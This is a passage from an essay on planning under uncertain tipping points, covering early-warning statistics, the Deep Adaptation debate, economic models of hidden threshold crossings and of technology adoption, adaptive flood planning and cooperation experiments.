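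Randomised records, like those in the Pueblo study, don't remove this problem. They show how often a trend appears by chance in a series of that kind, but not how often it appears in a series chosen because it ended badly.

Studies of collapses also can't show how often the warning signs appear without a collapse following. Suppose the signs appear before 80% of collapses and in 20% of the centuries without one, and that 5% of centuries end in collapse. A society that sees the signs then has only about a one in six chance of collapsing that century. The archaeological studies help to estimate the 80%, but estimating the 20% would require equally good records from a large sample of societies that didn't collapse.

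The lake experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose their lakes before anyone knew what would happen to them, and kept other lakes for comparison. No one can do that with a civilisation, but archaeologists could at least choose their regions and methods before looking at what happened to each population.

### Systems too slow to warn

Critical slowing down is hard to detect in a system that already responds slowly. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) pushed simple models with different response speeds past a threshold. They simulated one model, of a harvested resource such as a fishery, 100 times at each speed, with 2,500 measurements before the transition. Autocorrelation gave a significant warning in over 90% of runs when the resource responded quickly, but in only about 40% when it responded about five times more slowly.

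Increasing the pressure faster had a similar effect. There was a warning in every run when harvesting increased at the slowest rate, but when it increased eight times as fast, autocorrelation gave a warning in only 60% of runs. Even these conditions are generous, because a historian with one observation a year would need 2,500 years of records to match them, and would have only one run.

This is a problem for anyone relying on borrowed time, the interval between crossing a threshold and suffering the consequences. Slow systems have the longest interval, but monitoring is least likely to detect the crossing in them. Van der Bolt and colleagues cite fragmented English forests that still had not reached a new balance after a thousand years.

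Human populations may give little warning for a different reason. *The Invisible Cliff* models farming communities that settle empty land, grow comfortably for a long time, and then pass quickly into lasting hunger. In the model, they have few ways to foresee this more than several generations ahead. They could infer almost nothing from their steady growth up to that point about how much land was left.

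### Putting a date on it

Even a genuine warning doesn't indicate when the threshold will arrive. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen extrapolated warning signs in sea-surface temperatures and predicted that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. When Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 with different data and different ways of representing the circulation, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

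They gave three reasons. First, extrapolation assumes that the system will keep approaching its threshold in the same simple way. Second, ocean temperature is only an indirect measure of the current. Third, the older records are uneven. They have gaps, which researchers fill with estimates that can change the variance and autocorrelation, and measurement quality changed as ships and instruments improved, which may explain part of a trend in the data.

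Ben-Yami and colleagues argued that these records can't give a reliable date for a tipping point even if one is approaching. They did not conclude that the circulation is safe. Archaeological evidence is usually even sparser, and the meaning of a social statistic can change completely over a century, as when governments redefine unemployment. The Pueblo researchers picked the dates of the collapses by eye, which is reasonable for a collapse already in the record but impossible for a future one.

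### What monitoring could catch in time

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to respond. The change must remain reversible for longer than the total time it takes for effects to reach the data, for the test to detect them, and for people to agree and act. If a test takes 15 years to confirm a one-point change in growth and a government takes ten more to respond, the change must remain reversible for at least 25 years.

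Statistical monitoring is best suited to fast systems under slowly rising pressure, with frequent measurements and mostly small shocks. A lake fits this description, and a fishery with good data might too, because people can collect thousands of observations while the pressure builds. Large, sudden changes are also easy to detect. A four-percentage-point jump in growth would be detectable within two or three years, although the threshold crossing that caused it might have happened long before, as in Nordhaus's simulation.

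Statistical warnings are least likely to help with ice sheets, slow changes in institutions, and societies that a single outside shock could overturn. They can't identify a last chance, such as the final time the counter reaches zero, and the regime in the secret dictatorship could control the figures.

In slow systems, watching the cause often makes more sense than waiting for the effect. When a trade stops taking apprentices, its total membership barely changes in the first year, but the number of new apprentices drops to zero at once. Similarly, China's birth rate fell decades before its population stopped growing.

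This works only if someone already knows which cause matters and roughly how much change the system can withstand. The apprentice example is easy, because a trade that nobody joins will eventually die out. Greenland is harder, because scientists can measure the warming very accurately and still disagree about the threshold. In that case, monitoring can show how far the pressure has risen, but not whether it has already passed the threshold.

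## How to plan when the threshold may already be crossed

Monitoring can't always show whether a society has already crossed a threshold. People still have to decide whether to assume that it has and prepare, perhaps by moving homes away from the coast, or to assume that it hasn't and concentrate on prevention, perhaps by cutting emissions. Preparation and prevention compete for money and attention, and sometimes they conflict. A town that believes its fishery is doomed may sensibly catch what it can while there are still fish, but this could destroy a fishery that would otherwise have recovered.

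### Assuming that it is too late

In *Deep Adaptation* (2018), Jem Bendell urged people to plan as if it were already too late. A professor at the University of Cumbria who had worked on sustainability for more than 20 years, he concluded from recent climate research that societies would soon collapse, by which he meant an uneven end to people's normal ways of getting food, shelter, security and meaning. Reviewers at an academic journal wanted major changes, so his institute released the paper itself, and people downloaded it more than half a million times in the following year.

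Bendell proposed four questions for communities to discuss. What do we most want to keep? What should we let go of to avoid making matters worse? What can we bring back to help us? With what and whom can we make peace? Letting go might mean withdrawing from coastlines or shutting down vulnerable industrial plants, and bringing things back might mean eating what is in season. Bendell also wanted people to work out how to make drugs such as aspirin on a small scale.

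Three scientists in the climate movement, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020), made the most detailed criticism in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*. They argued that climate research does not show collapse to be inevitable. Bendell had relied on one scientist's prediction that the Arctic would soon lose all its summer ice and that this would greatly speed up warming. The ice lasted longer than predicted, and other research puts the extra warming from ice-free summers at only about 0.15°C. Bendell had also warned of methane escaping from the Arctic, but permafrost and the seabed there release about 2 to 10 million tons a year, compared with about 100 million from fossil fuels.

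They also objected to the step from "non-linear" to "unstoppable". An epidemic grows non-linearly, but social distancing can still bring it under control. Growth can also slow on its own, so someone who knew nothing about biology might watch a newborn grow and wrongly predict that it would be 100 feet tall at age 80.

These objections defeat the claim that collapse is inevitable, but they don't show that it is unlikely. Nicholas and colleagues themselves think some form of collapse is plausible if governments do too little. Bendell called collapse inevitable in the original abstract, but in the 2020 revision presents this as a personal belief and concedes that the paper doesn't prove it. Bendell also wrote that cutting emissions matters more than ever, because nobody can be sure where the point of no return is until it has passed. That reason would not apply for someone who assumed it was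 already too late.

The two sides also disagree about how the belief affects people. Nicholas and colleagues cite a survey of 50,000 people in which those who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to act on it or support policies against it. Lefroy's *A doomscrollers guide to climate hyperbole* cites the climate scientist Michael Mann, who lists doomsayers alongside deniers as opponents of climate action. Bendell's reply in openDemocracy, *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, cites an early study in which people who expected collapse were more likely to take a lead in their communities. The survey shows only a correlation, and people who don't want to act may find it convenient to believe that nothing can be done. In any case, a belief's effect on morale is not evidence of whether it is true.

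Bendell is right that preparation can be worthwhile even if collapse is uncertain. It may make sense to move a hospital off a flood plain when there is a 30% chance of a flood. But some of the proposals, such as shutting down industrial plants, would be expensive mistakes if collapse never came. How far to go therefore depends on how likely it is that the threshold has already been crossed.

### The argument that only then do actions matter

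A common argument for the opposite assumption seems to make that probability irrelevant. If the threshold has been crossed, nothing we do will make any difference, but if it hasn't, our actions may be decisive. So we should act as if it hasn't, however unlikely that is.

This argument about action lets people think that the crossing has probably happened and still work on prevention. People often confuse it with a weaker argument about what to believe. Bendell describes being told that it can't be too late to stop climate change, because otherwise nobody would find the energy to keep trying. He rightly rejects this, since needing a belief doesn't make it true.

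A plan can't ignore the probability that the threshold has already been crossed, because prevention costs money whether or not it is too late. Suppose a prevention programme costs 5 and would avoid a loss of 100 if the threshold is still ahead. It is worth the money only if there is more than a 5% chance that the threshold is still ahead.

The more serious problem is the premise that nothing makes a difference once the threshold has been crossed. Suppose a government can afford either prevention or preparation, and that each would reduce its losses as follows.

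| | Threshold still ahead | Threshold already crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 60 | 0 |
| Preparation | 10 | 40 |

If the chance that the threshold has been crossed is 50%, prevention saves 30 on average and preparation saves 25. At 70%, prevention saves 18 and preparation 31. Preparation becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds about 56%. If the 40 in the table were zero, prevention would be the better choice at any probability. The argument for always choosing prevention therefore holds only when a crossing leaves people with nothing useful to do.

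In the cases people worry about, action can usually still make a difference after a threshold has been crossed. Even if an ice sheet is certain to melt, slower melting gives coastal cities more time to prepare. Nicholas and colleagues similarly write that societal collapse comes in different kinds and degrees, and that people can limit the harm at every step. Yet they also argue that if collapse were inevitable, there would be no point in rebelling against governments that were about to fall. These claims don't fit together well. If people can always limit the harm, they may have good reason to put pressure on a government even when some kind of collapse is certain, for instance to make it share food fairly.

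### Calculating the legacy of the past

Economists used to build one of two assumptions into their models. In some models, the catastrophe is certain to come and the planner can only delay or soften it. In others, it strikes as soon as the threshold is crossed, so a planner who has seen no catastrophe knows that none has been triggered. Liski and Salanié developed a model that includes both kinds as special cases.

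The planner controls a stock, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people infected in an epidemic. Raising the stock brings benefits, but there is a threshold at some unknown level, and the planner can only assign a probability to each level where it might be. The planner can't observe the crossing, only the arrival of a catastrophe, and the damage depends on how high the stock is by then.

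The legacy of the past, the probability of a crossing that has not yet shown itself, follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. There are two ways to have seen no catastrophe so far. The threshold may be higher than any level the stock has reached, or the stock may have crossed it and the catastrophe may still be on its way. The legacy is the share of the total probability that belongs to the second possibility:

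π = C / (1 − F(M) + C)

Here M is the highest level the stock has ever reached, and F(M) is the probability, judged before anyone raised the stock, that the threshold is below M. C is the probability that the stock has crossed the threshold without the catastrophe having arrived yet:

C = ∫ f(s) e^(−α(t − T(s))) ds, over all levels s below M

In this formula, f(s) is the probability density of the threshold at level s, T(s) is the date when the stock first passed that level, t is today's date, and α is 1 divided by the average delay. The exponential term is the chance that a catastrophe triggered at T(s) has not yet happened.

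Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the average delay is 20 years, and the stock jumps from 0 to 50. Out of a thousand societies in this position, about 500 have crossed their threshold, so the legacy is 50%. After 20 years, the catastrophe has struck 316 of those 500, leaving 184 that have crossed without knowing it. Together with the 500 that never crossed, that makes 684 societies that have not had a catastrophe, and the legacy for each is 184/684, or 27%. After 60 years, only about 25 of the societies that crossed have not yet been struck, and the legacy is down to 5%.

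If the stock instead rises evenly to 50 over 50 years, the legacy at the end is also 27%. The early steps have had decades to cause a catastrophe and haven't, so they are probably safe. Most of the remaining risk comes from the latest steps.

| History of the stock | Legacy |
|---|---|
| Sudden rise to 50, just completed | 50% |
| Sudden rise to 50, then 20 quiet years | 27% |
| Sudden rise to 50, then 60 quiet years | 5% |
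| Even rise to 50 over 50 years, just completed | 27% |
| Even rise to 50 over 50 years, then 20 quiet years | 12% |

The current level of the stock isn't enough to work out the risk. In an earlier version of their paper, Liski and Salanié noted that slow histories carry more information than fast ones.

But years without a catastrophe are reassuring only if a society stops taking new risks. If the stock keeps rising by 1 a year and nothing goes wrong, the legacy is still 16% when the stock reaches 25, 27% at 50 and 50% at 80. After 80 years without a catastrophe, people might take that record as proof that the warnings were exaggerated, even though there would be a 50% chance that one was already on its way.

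### Whether to take one more step

Suppose the planner considers raising the stock by one more unit and then keeping it there. The legacy, π, is the chance that a catastrophe will arrive even if the planner takes no more risks. If D is the damage it would do at the present level of the stock, the expected damage is π × D, which the planner discounts because it lies in the future.

One more unit raises this expected damage in two ways. It might cross the threshold, if the stock hasn't crossed it already. And if a catastrophe is already on its way, a higher stock will make it worse. Liski and Salanié show that a planner who is raising the stock should stop when the gain from one more unit equals

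α/(α + δ) × [(1 − π) × ρ × D + π × D′]

Here ρ is the chance that the next unit crosses the threshold, given that the stock hasn't already crossed it, and D′ is the extra damage that one more unit would add to a catastrophe. The legacy sets the weight on each risk. When it is close to zero, the planner worries almost entirely about triggering a catastrophe, and as it approaches 1, the concern shifts to making one worse.

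The fraction in front is the discount, and δ is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future. With a rate of 3% and an average delay of 20 years, the fraction is about 0.63, so the planner counts 63% of the damage. With an average delay of 200 years, it falls to 0.14. A planner who discounts at 0.1% a year would count 83% of the damage at the same 200-year delay. Two people who agree about every physical fact can therefore disagree about whether to stop, because one of them cares more about people living two centuries from now.

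The effect of the legacy depends on how much lowering the stock would reduce the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose the stock is at 50 in the earlier example, where the next unit has a 2% chance of crossing a threshold that is still ahead. A catastrophe at this level would do damage of 100, and the discount rate is 3%. The table gives the expected cost of one more unit if it would add 0.5 to the damage and if it would add 4.

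| Legacy | Cost if one more unit adds 0.5 to the damage | Cost if one more unit adds 4 to the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 27% | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 1.88 |
| 100% | 0.31 | 2.50 |

In the middle column, the cost falls as the legacy rises. If one more unit is worth 0.9, the planner should stop at a legacy of 27% but go on at 50%. In the right-hand column the cost rises, so a planner who thinks it may be too late has more reason to be careful.

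### When cutting back does little

Liski and Salanié prove a theorem for each situation. The first covers catastrophes that are about equally bad whatever the stock is when they arrive. If planning starts while the stock is still low, the best policy is to let it rise and then hold it steady permanently. The best level to stop at is higher when the legacy at that point is higher, because a planner who thinks the benefits will probably end soon anyway has a reason to enjoy them now.

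They illustrate this with an epidemic that might overwhelm the health system and a planner who cares much more about the economy than about deaths. Starting from an infection level of 32, this planner would stop at 50 if certain that no catastrophe was on its way, and at 110 if certain that one was. Between these two cases, the planner tolerates more infections in the end when the legacy at the start is higher. If there were no risk of catastrophe at all, the planner would let infections reach 300.

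By the same reasoning, if the legacy is above a critical level in a simple model of carbon emissions, the best policy is to emit as much as possible forever, even though this makes a catastrophe certain. Liski and Salanié call this attitude fatalism and show that it can be rational.

Continuing to emit because "it's too late" is rational only if further emissions would do little to worsen the catastrophe. Anyone who argues this way has to defend that claim as well as the claim that a threshold has been crossed. For sea-level rise, the claim about further emissions looks false, because later emissions still affect how fast the ice melts.

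### When cutting back does a lot

The second theorem covers catastrophes that are much worse when the stock is high. If the legacy is high enough, the planner should cut the stock at first. If no catastrophe occurs, the legacy falls, and the planner can eventually let the stock rise again.

Returning to the old maximum can't trigger anything new, because the stock has already crossed any threshold below that level. Whether to go further depends on where a planner who was sure of not having crossed the threshold would stop. If the old maximum is above that stopping level, the stock returns to the maximum and stays there. If it is below, the stock eventually approaches the stopping level. Either way, the legacy affects how far and for how long the planner cuts back, but not where the stock ends up.

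This assumes that the best policy keeps the stock below the highest level at which the threshold could lie. Liski and Salanié think this usually holds if damage grows faster and faster as the stock rises.

In their second epidemic example, the planner cares more about preventing deaths, and infections are already at 230 when planning begins. The best policy starts with a complete lockdown, which lasts longer if the legacy is 90% than if it is 10%. Infections fall sharply and then, if the health system holds, slowly return to 230.

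In the carbon model, the best plan can depend on how quickly the stock built up. Suppose each unit of emissions is worth 1 to society and adds 4 to the damage from a catastrophe, or 2.5 after discounting. The planner should then cut back first if the legacy is above 1/2.5, or 40%. In the earlier example, two societies have the same stock of 50, the same values and the same initial beliefs about the threshold. The one whose stock had just jumped to 50 would have a legacy of 50% and should cut back. The one that had taken 50 years to get there would have a legacy of 27% and should hold steady.

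Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why similar countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden imposed fairly lenient rules, and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. Finland and Norway acted early and strictly, as if they could still prevent the worst. Over the three pandemic years, the countries had excess deaths of similar magnitude.

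The comparison is suggestive but doesn't fit the theorems closely. Believing that it was too late would have made Sweden more lenient only if cutting infections did little to make a catastrophe less severe. If it did a lot, the same belief would have been a reason for a stricter lockdown. Tegnell's claim was also about the spread of the virus, not the breakdown of a health system. A country could be certain that nearly everyone would catch the virus and still have good reason to stop them all from catching it in the same month.

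### From epidemics to civilisations

The model gives clear answers because its planner has a probability for every possible position of the threshold and knows the average delay exactly. Doctors can estimate some of this for an epidemic from earlier outbreaks, but there is no set of past cases from which to estimate it for the political lock-in of a whole civilisation.

The delay matters most. If it averaged 200 years instead of 20, a society whose stock had jumped to 50 would still have a legacy of 43% after 60 quiet years, rather than 5%. If the society thinks the two averages are equally likely, its legacy is 28% after 60 quiet years and still 16% after 200. A society sure of the 20-year average would put its legacy after 200 quiet years at less than one in 20,000. Being slightly too sure of the delay can therefore lead a society to greatly overestimate its safety.

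How much a society learns from quiet years also depends on how the delay is distributed. Liski and Salanié assume that a triggered catastrophe is equally likely to arrive in any year, however long it has been pending, which they say keeps the mathematics manageable. This assumption makes the first quiet years very informative. The two-state lake, by contrast, stays quiet for a long time and then changes quickly. If every catastrophe arrived exactly 100 years after its crossing, a society could live through 99 quiet years without learning anything, and its legacy would drop from 50% to zero in the hundredth.

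The model also rules out undoing a crossing. Where a crossing can be undone, as it can for a while with the lake, the case for cutting back early is stronger than the theorems imply. That case is strongest when the legacy is high, which is when fatalism is most tempting.

A civilisation may also have several thresholds. If there are five independent ones, each with a legacy of 27%, there is a 79% chance that at least one has already been crossed, even though each has a 73% chance of not having been crossed. "Is it too late?" is then too vague a question to plan with, because it may be too late to prevent one catastrophe but not another. A society may need to prepare for the first while preventing the second.

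A civilisation also has no single planner. People who profit from raising the stock have a reason to argue that the threshold is far away and, when that stops being believable, that we have already crossed it and cutting back would achieve nothing. Rival countries may also go on taking risks because each expects the others to. However, in a two-country version of the model, Liski and Salanié found that one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop too, and sometimes produces the best outcome for both. In ordinary contests over a shared resource, one side's restraint usually encourages the other to take more.

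The assumption that transfers worst is that everyone can see the catastrophe when it arrives. A society can learn from quiet years only if a crossing would eventually become visible. In the secret dictatorship, the lock-in never does. If no crossing would ever become visible, a legacy that starts at 50% stays at 50% however many quiet years pass.

A mixture is more realistic. Suppose half of all crossings would become visible after an average of 20 years and half never would. After the sudden rise to 50, the legacy falls from 50% to 34% in 60 quiet years. It then hardly moves, because it cannot fall below a third. A planner who cuts back and waits will gain some reassurance in those 60 years, but very little from waiting longer.

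When a threshold may already have been crossed, people can learn more by testing whether they can still change course than by waiting for something to go wrong. Suppose a serious attempt at political reform would succeed half the time in an open society and never in a locked-in one. If the initial probability that the society is locked in is 50%, three failures in a row raise it to 89%, while a single success lowers it to zero. Real attempts are harder to interpret because a secure regime can grant small reforms without endangering its hold on power. The test has to be a reform that a locked-in regime would refuse, such as letting the opposition win an election and take power.

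## Keeping options open and setting limits in advance

A society that can still change course has to avoid losing that ability by accident. It can delay irreversible steps until it knows more, or set limits now that will bind whoever is in charge later.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should demand a higher return from an irreversible step than from a reversible one. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

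Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide in ten years. The dam would earn 10 in the first decade. Its value after that depends on what the valley contains, which biologists will know by the end of the decade. There is a 50% chance that the valley is ordinary, in which case the dam is worth another 50, and a 50% chance that it contains something so valuable that keeping it flooded means a net loss of 40.

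| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never build | 0 |
| Build now, and the dam is permanent | 15 |
| Wait, and build only if the valley is ordinary | 25 |
| Build now, if removing the dam later would cost nothing and restore the valley | 35 |

A government that compares building the dam now with never building it will build, and will miss the better choice of waiting. Waiting gives up the 10 that the dam would earn in its first decade, but removes a 50% chance of losing 40, which is worth 20. The government should build at once only if the dam would earn more than 20 in that decade. Waiting is better here even though the government cares only about the average result. If it could remove the dam and get the valley back, it should build straight away.

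Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning can make early decisions more or less cautious, depending on how the costs and benefits vary with each choice. Suppose a town can build a sea wall for 30, and there is a 50% chance that the sea will rise enough to do damage of 100 without it. If nobody expects to learn more, the town should build the wall now. But if scientists will know in ten years whether the sea will rise that much, and the town could still put up an emergency wall for 40, waiting costs only 20 on average, so the prospect of learning is a reason to do less now.

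Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) call this strategy "learn then act", but point out that waiting may also increase the risk faced later. If a town that waits has a one in five chance of not finishing its emergency wall in time, waiting costs 30 on average and no longer has any advantage. In climate policy, the usual conclusion is that countries should cut emissions more now if they expect better information later, but Guillouet and Martimort (2026) mention in *Acting in the Darkness* that the same expectation raises emissions in some settings. Option value, the worth of keeping a choice open, therefore doesn't always favour precaution. It favours whichever step is easier to undo, and building a wall is also hard to undo because much of the money can't be recovered.

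### Collingridge's dilemma

The dam example assumes that the choice will be just as easy in ten years, which is usually not true of new technologies. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

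In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the subsidy needed to rescue the losing technology grows with every new user of the winner. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that stay easy to correct, since he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. This advice is hard to follow when the most useful technology is also the hardest to correct.

### Adopting slowly or learning by use

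*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for slow adoption. In its model, a new technology such as generative AI can spread through every sector of the economy and improves faster than the old one. The new technology may also turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors using the new technology will be unable to switch back to the old one. The damage is greater if the technology has become more capable by then.

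Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. In one example, the chance starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years on average. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

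A technology that improves faster can warrant slower adoption, because its potential damage also grows faster and because more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. This doesn't apply to every sector. With the same numbers, faster improvement means that the safest sector should adopt after about 9 years instead of 18, and the most dangerous one after about 59 instead of 43.

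These long delays depend heavily on the assumption that the damage lasts forever and keeps growing with the technology. The planner discounts the future at 4% a year. If the technology grows at 2.6% a year, the discounted total of permanent damage is about 71 times the first year's damage, and if it grows at 3.8%, the total is 500 times. If people are expected to find ways to limit the harm within a few decades, the multiple is much smaller and the justified delay is shorter. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement in the technology is a reason to adopt it faster.

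In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since a use that harms democracy can be profitable for a social media company. A uniform tax would slow adoption everywhere without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while letting the others choose freely.

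Their model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and objects that many harms appear only in real use. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

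Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 35% chance that the technology is harmful and would do damage of 3 per period. The expected damage is 1.05, so a planner who couldn't learn anything would never adopt it. If people can withdraw the technology, adopting it everywhere loses only 0.05 on average in the first period and shows for certain whether it is safe. The 65% chance of gaining 1 in the second period adds 0.65 on average, so the plan is worth 0.60. If people can't withdraw it, full adoption loses 0.10 on average over the two periods, but a trial covering 46% of the economy is still worth about 0.10.

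The alternative is to wait one period for a laboratory test. With these numbers, the test has to catch more than 93% of harmful technologies to be better than live use if the technology can be withdrawn, but only 22% if it can't. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less than their conclusions suggest, and a planner would need to know how good the test is and whether the technology could realistically be withdrawn. Gans thinks laboratory testing suits medicines and building materials but works less well where the harm depends on how people change their behaviour, as with a new social media algorithm.

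Neither model covers a harm that stays hidden for decades. Gans assumes a harm can become visible before the next decision, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume everyone will recognise the disaster when it arrives. A ten-year trial would reveal little about an effect that takes thirty years to appear, and by then the technology might be impossible to withdraw.

### Caps on early actions

Any cautious plan also depends on later governments sticking to it. Louise Guillouët and David Martimort have studied what happens when governments don't. Their model is like Liski and Salanié's, except that the benefits come from current activity, such as burning fuel, rather than from the stock that activity adds to.

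Guillouët and Martimort first work out what an ideal planner would do. In one of their examples, there is a 90% chance that the threshold was crossed before the start, and otherwise it lies at a stock of 10. The planner begins with an activity level of 1.85, close to the 2 that would be best if the future didn't matter, because there is probably nothing left to protect. The longer no catastrophe comes, the more likely it is that there is still something to protect, so the planner cuts back. After five units of time, the chance of an early crossing is down to about 6%, and the planner is slightly more careful than one who had known all along that the threshold lay ahead.

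Real officials may not learn this way. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouët and Martimort, 2026) models officials who each hold power briefly and start from the same fixed belief, ignoring the evidence from the quiet years. If officials overrate the legacy of the past, they act too freely, like the fatalists in Liski and Salanié's model, and a temporary cap on early activity can raise welfare. If they underrate it, they are too cautious, and a minimum level of activity may help instead. Guillouët and Martimort prove the case for a cap only for very short caps, and only when the later threshold is very near or very far away.

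Their result is a formula, so the size of the gain depends on the case. If the best cap would cut activity by c*, a cap that cuts it by c changes welfare, per unit of time, by

c × c* − c²/2

The best cap therefore produces a gain of c*²/2, and a cap that cuts activity by more than 2c* is worse than no cap.

This example uses the values from the paper's illustration, with the later threshold at a stock of 1. If officials think there is a 50% chance that the crossing has happened, when the best estimate is 25%, they choose an activity level of 0.69 when left to decide for themselves.

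| Cap on activity | Change in welfare per unit of time |
|---|---|
| 0.53 (the best cap) | +0.013 |
| 0.36 | 0 |
| 0 (a complete ban) | −0.125 |

The best cap gains about 3% of the activity's benefit, while a ban loses about nine times that amount. If the officials' estimate was right, a cap of 0.53 loses exactly as much as it would have gained if the estimate had been wrong. A strict cap can therefore cause a much larger loss than a mild one, which can gain or lose only a little.

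Whoever sets the cap also has to know whether officials are likely to be too cautious or not cautious enough, and the two economists' own work shows how easily that can change. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020) found that a fixed-term cap helps if an early crossing is unlikely, but does harm if people would notice a crossing at once. In *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024), officials who can't see what their predecessors did become too cautious even without a cap, although simulations suggested that this does little harm. The 2026 paper suggests that independent agencies with long institutional memories would need caps less. Creating such agencies may be a safer reform, because nobody would have to guess the officials' bias.

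A limit can also fail because of how it is written. Many laws include some version of the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harm even before the science is certain. To avoid forbidding everything, such a rule has to ignore some risks. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two obvious ways of doing this cause problems. If the rule ignores small increases in risk, it can produce circular preferences, much like those of Quinn's self-torturer. If it ignores any risk below a fixed level, officials can't safely judge policies one at a time. For example, a government might approve a hundred projects that each carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 10%, which the same rule would have forbidden in a single project. A limit on the running total, such as a carbon budget, avoids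 this, but somebody then has to divide the total among the projects.

### Preparing the next step in advance

A fixed limit takes no account of what people learn later. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues proposed a more flexible procedure called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners list the measures they could take and work out the conditions under which each would stop working. They draw a map, like a metro map, of the routes from each measure to those that could replace it, and choose a first step that leaves good routes open. They also decide which measurements to watch, called signposts, and the values, called triggers, at which the next step should start. Meanwhile they prepare for that step, for instance by reserving land.

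London plans its flood defences this way. The Thames Barrier has protected the city since the early 1980s. When the Environment Agency drew up its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, it expected the sea to rise by about 90 cm this century but also worked out what to do if it rose by as much as 2.7 metres. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, and reviews the plan regularly. Its 2023 update called for central London's riverside defences to be raised by 2050, 15 years earlier than previously planned. The agency also wants a decision by 2040 on how to upgrade or replace the barrier, with the work finished by 2070. Deferring that decision spared the city from paying in 2012 for a new barrier that it might not have needed for generations.

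The procedure can fail if the trigger comes too late. Suppose a barrier can cope with another 90 cm of sea-level rise, the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. Planners would set the trigger at 60 cm. If the sea is rising by 2 cm a year by the time it reaches the trigger, the remaining margin lasts 15 years, and the city spends the next 15 without adequate protection. If officials also take ten years to accept that the sea has reached the trigger, that period grows to 25 years. To allow for both problems, planners would have to set the trigger at 10 cm, which is hardly different from starting now.

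Detecting a change in a noisy trend can take decades, so planners need a fallback that doesn't depend on detecting it. One option is to set a default date when work begins unless the evidence shows that it is safe to wait longer. Missing the change then leads to building too early, which wastes money but doesn't leave the city exposed to flooding.

Engineers know how much water London's barrier can hold back because they designed it, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for an ice sheet or a political system. Planners dealing with those systems may therefore set a trigger for action that lies beyond the threshold they are trying to avoid crossing.

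### Getting a group to respect a limit

An uncertain threshold also makes cooperation harder. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in an experiment published in 2012, with 400 participants in groups of ten. Each player had €20 and 20 chips, ten worth €0.10 and ten worth €1. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

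When players know the threshold, it pays to contribute if the others do. If the group needs one more chip to reach the threshold of 150, a player who keeps a €1 chip saves 95 cents and loses €15. If everybody contributes an equal share of the 150 chips, each player ends up with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody contributes.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes the chip, who also gets the usual 5 cents, so the player gets back only 20 cents for giving up €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. The group would therefore do best if everyone contributed everything, even though each player does better by holding back.

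Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, even when they didn't know how large the loss would be. Groups that didn't know the threshold contributed fewer than 100 chips on average, too few to avoid catastrophe even at the lowest possible threshold. They had discussed targets and made pledges, but gave less than they had promised.

In a second study, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Groups almost always failed to avoid the catastrophe until the range was very narrow, when they often succeeded. The payoffs explain why. It is in a player's own interest to contribute a €1 chip only if doing so reduces their expected loss by at least 95 cents, which requires a range of less than about 16 chips. Halving the range from 100 chips to 50 would leave everyone with the same reason to hold back.

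If countries behave like these players, better estimates of a threshold may do little for cooperation until they are very precise, and estimates for Greenland still differ by more than a degree. An agreed target doesn't solve the problem either, because missing it slightly has no definite consequence. But the players were strangers playing for small sums, with no way to punish anyone who broke a pledge. Governments deal with each other for decades and can impose trade penalties, which would make it expensive for a country to contribute too little, even when nobody knows where the threshold is.

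### When keeping options open fails

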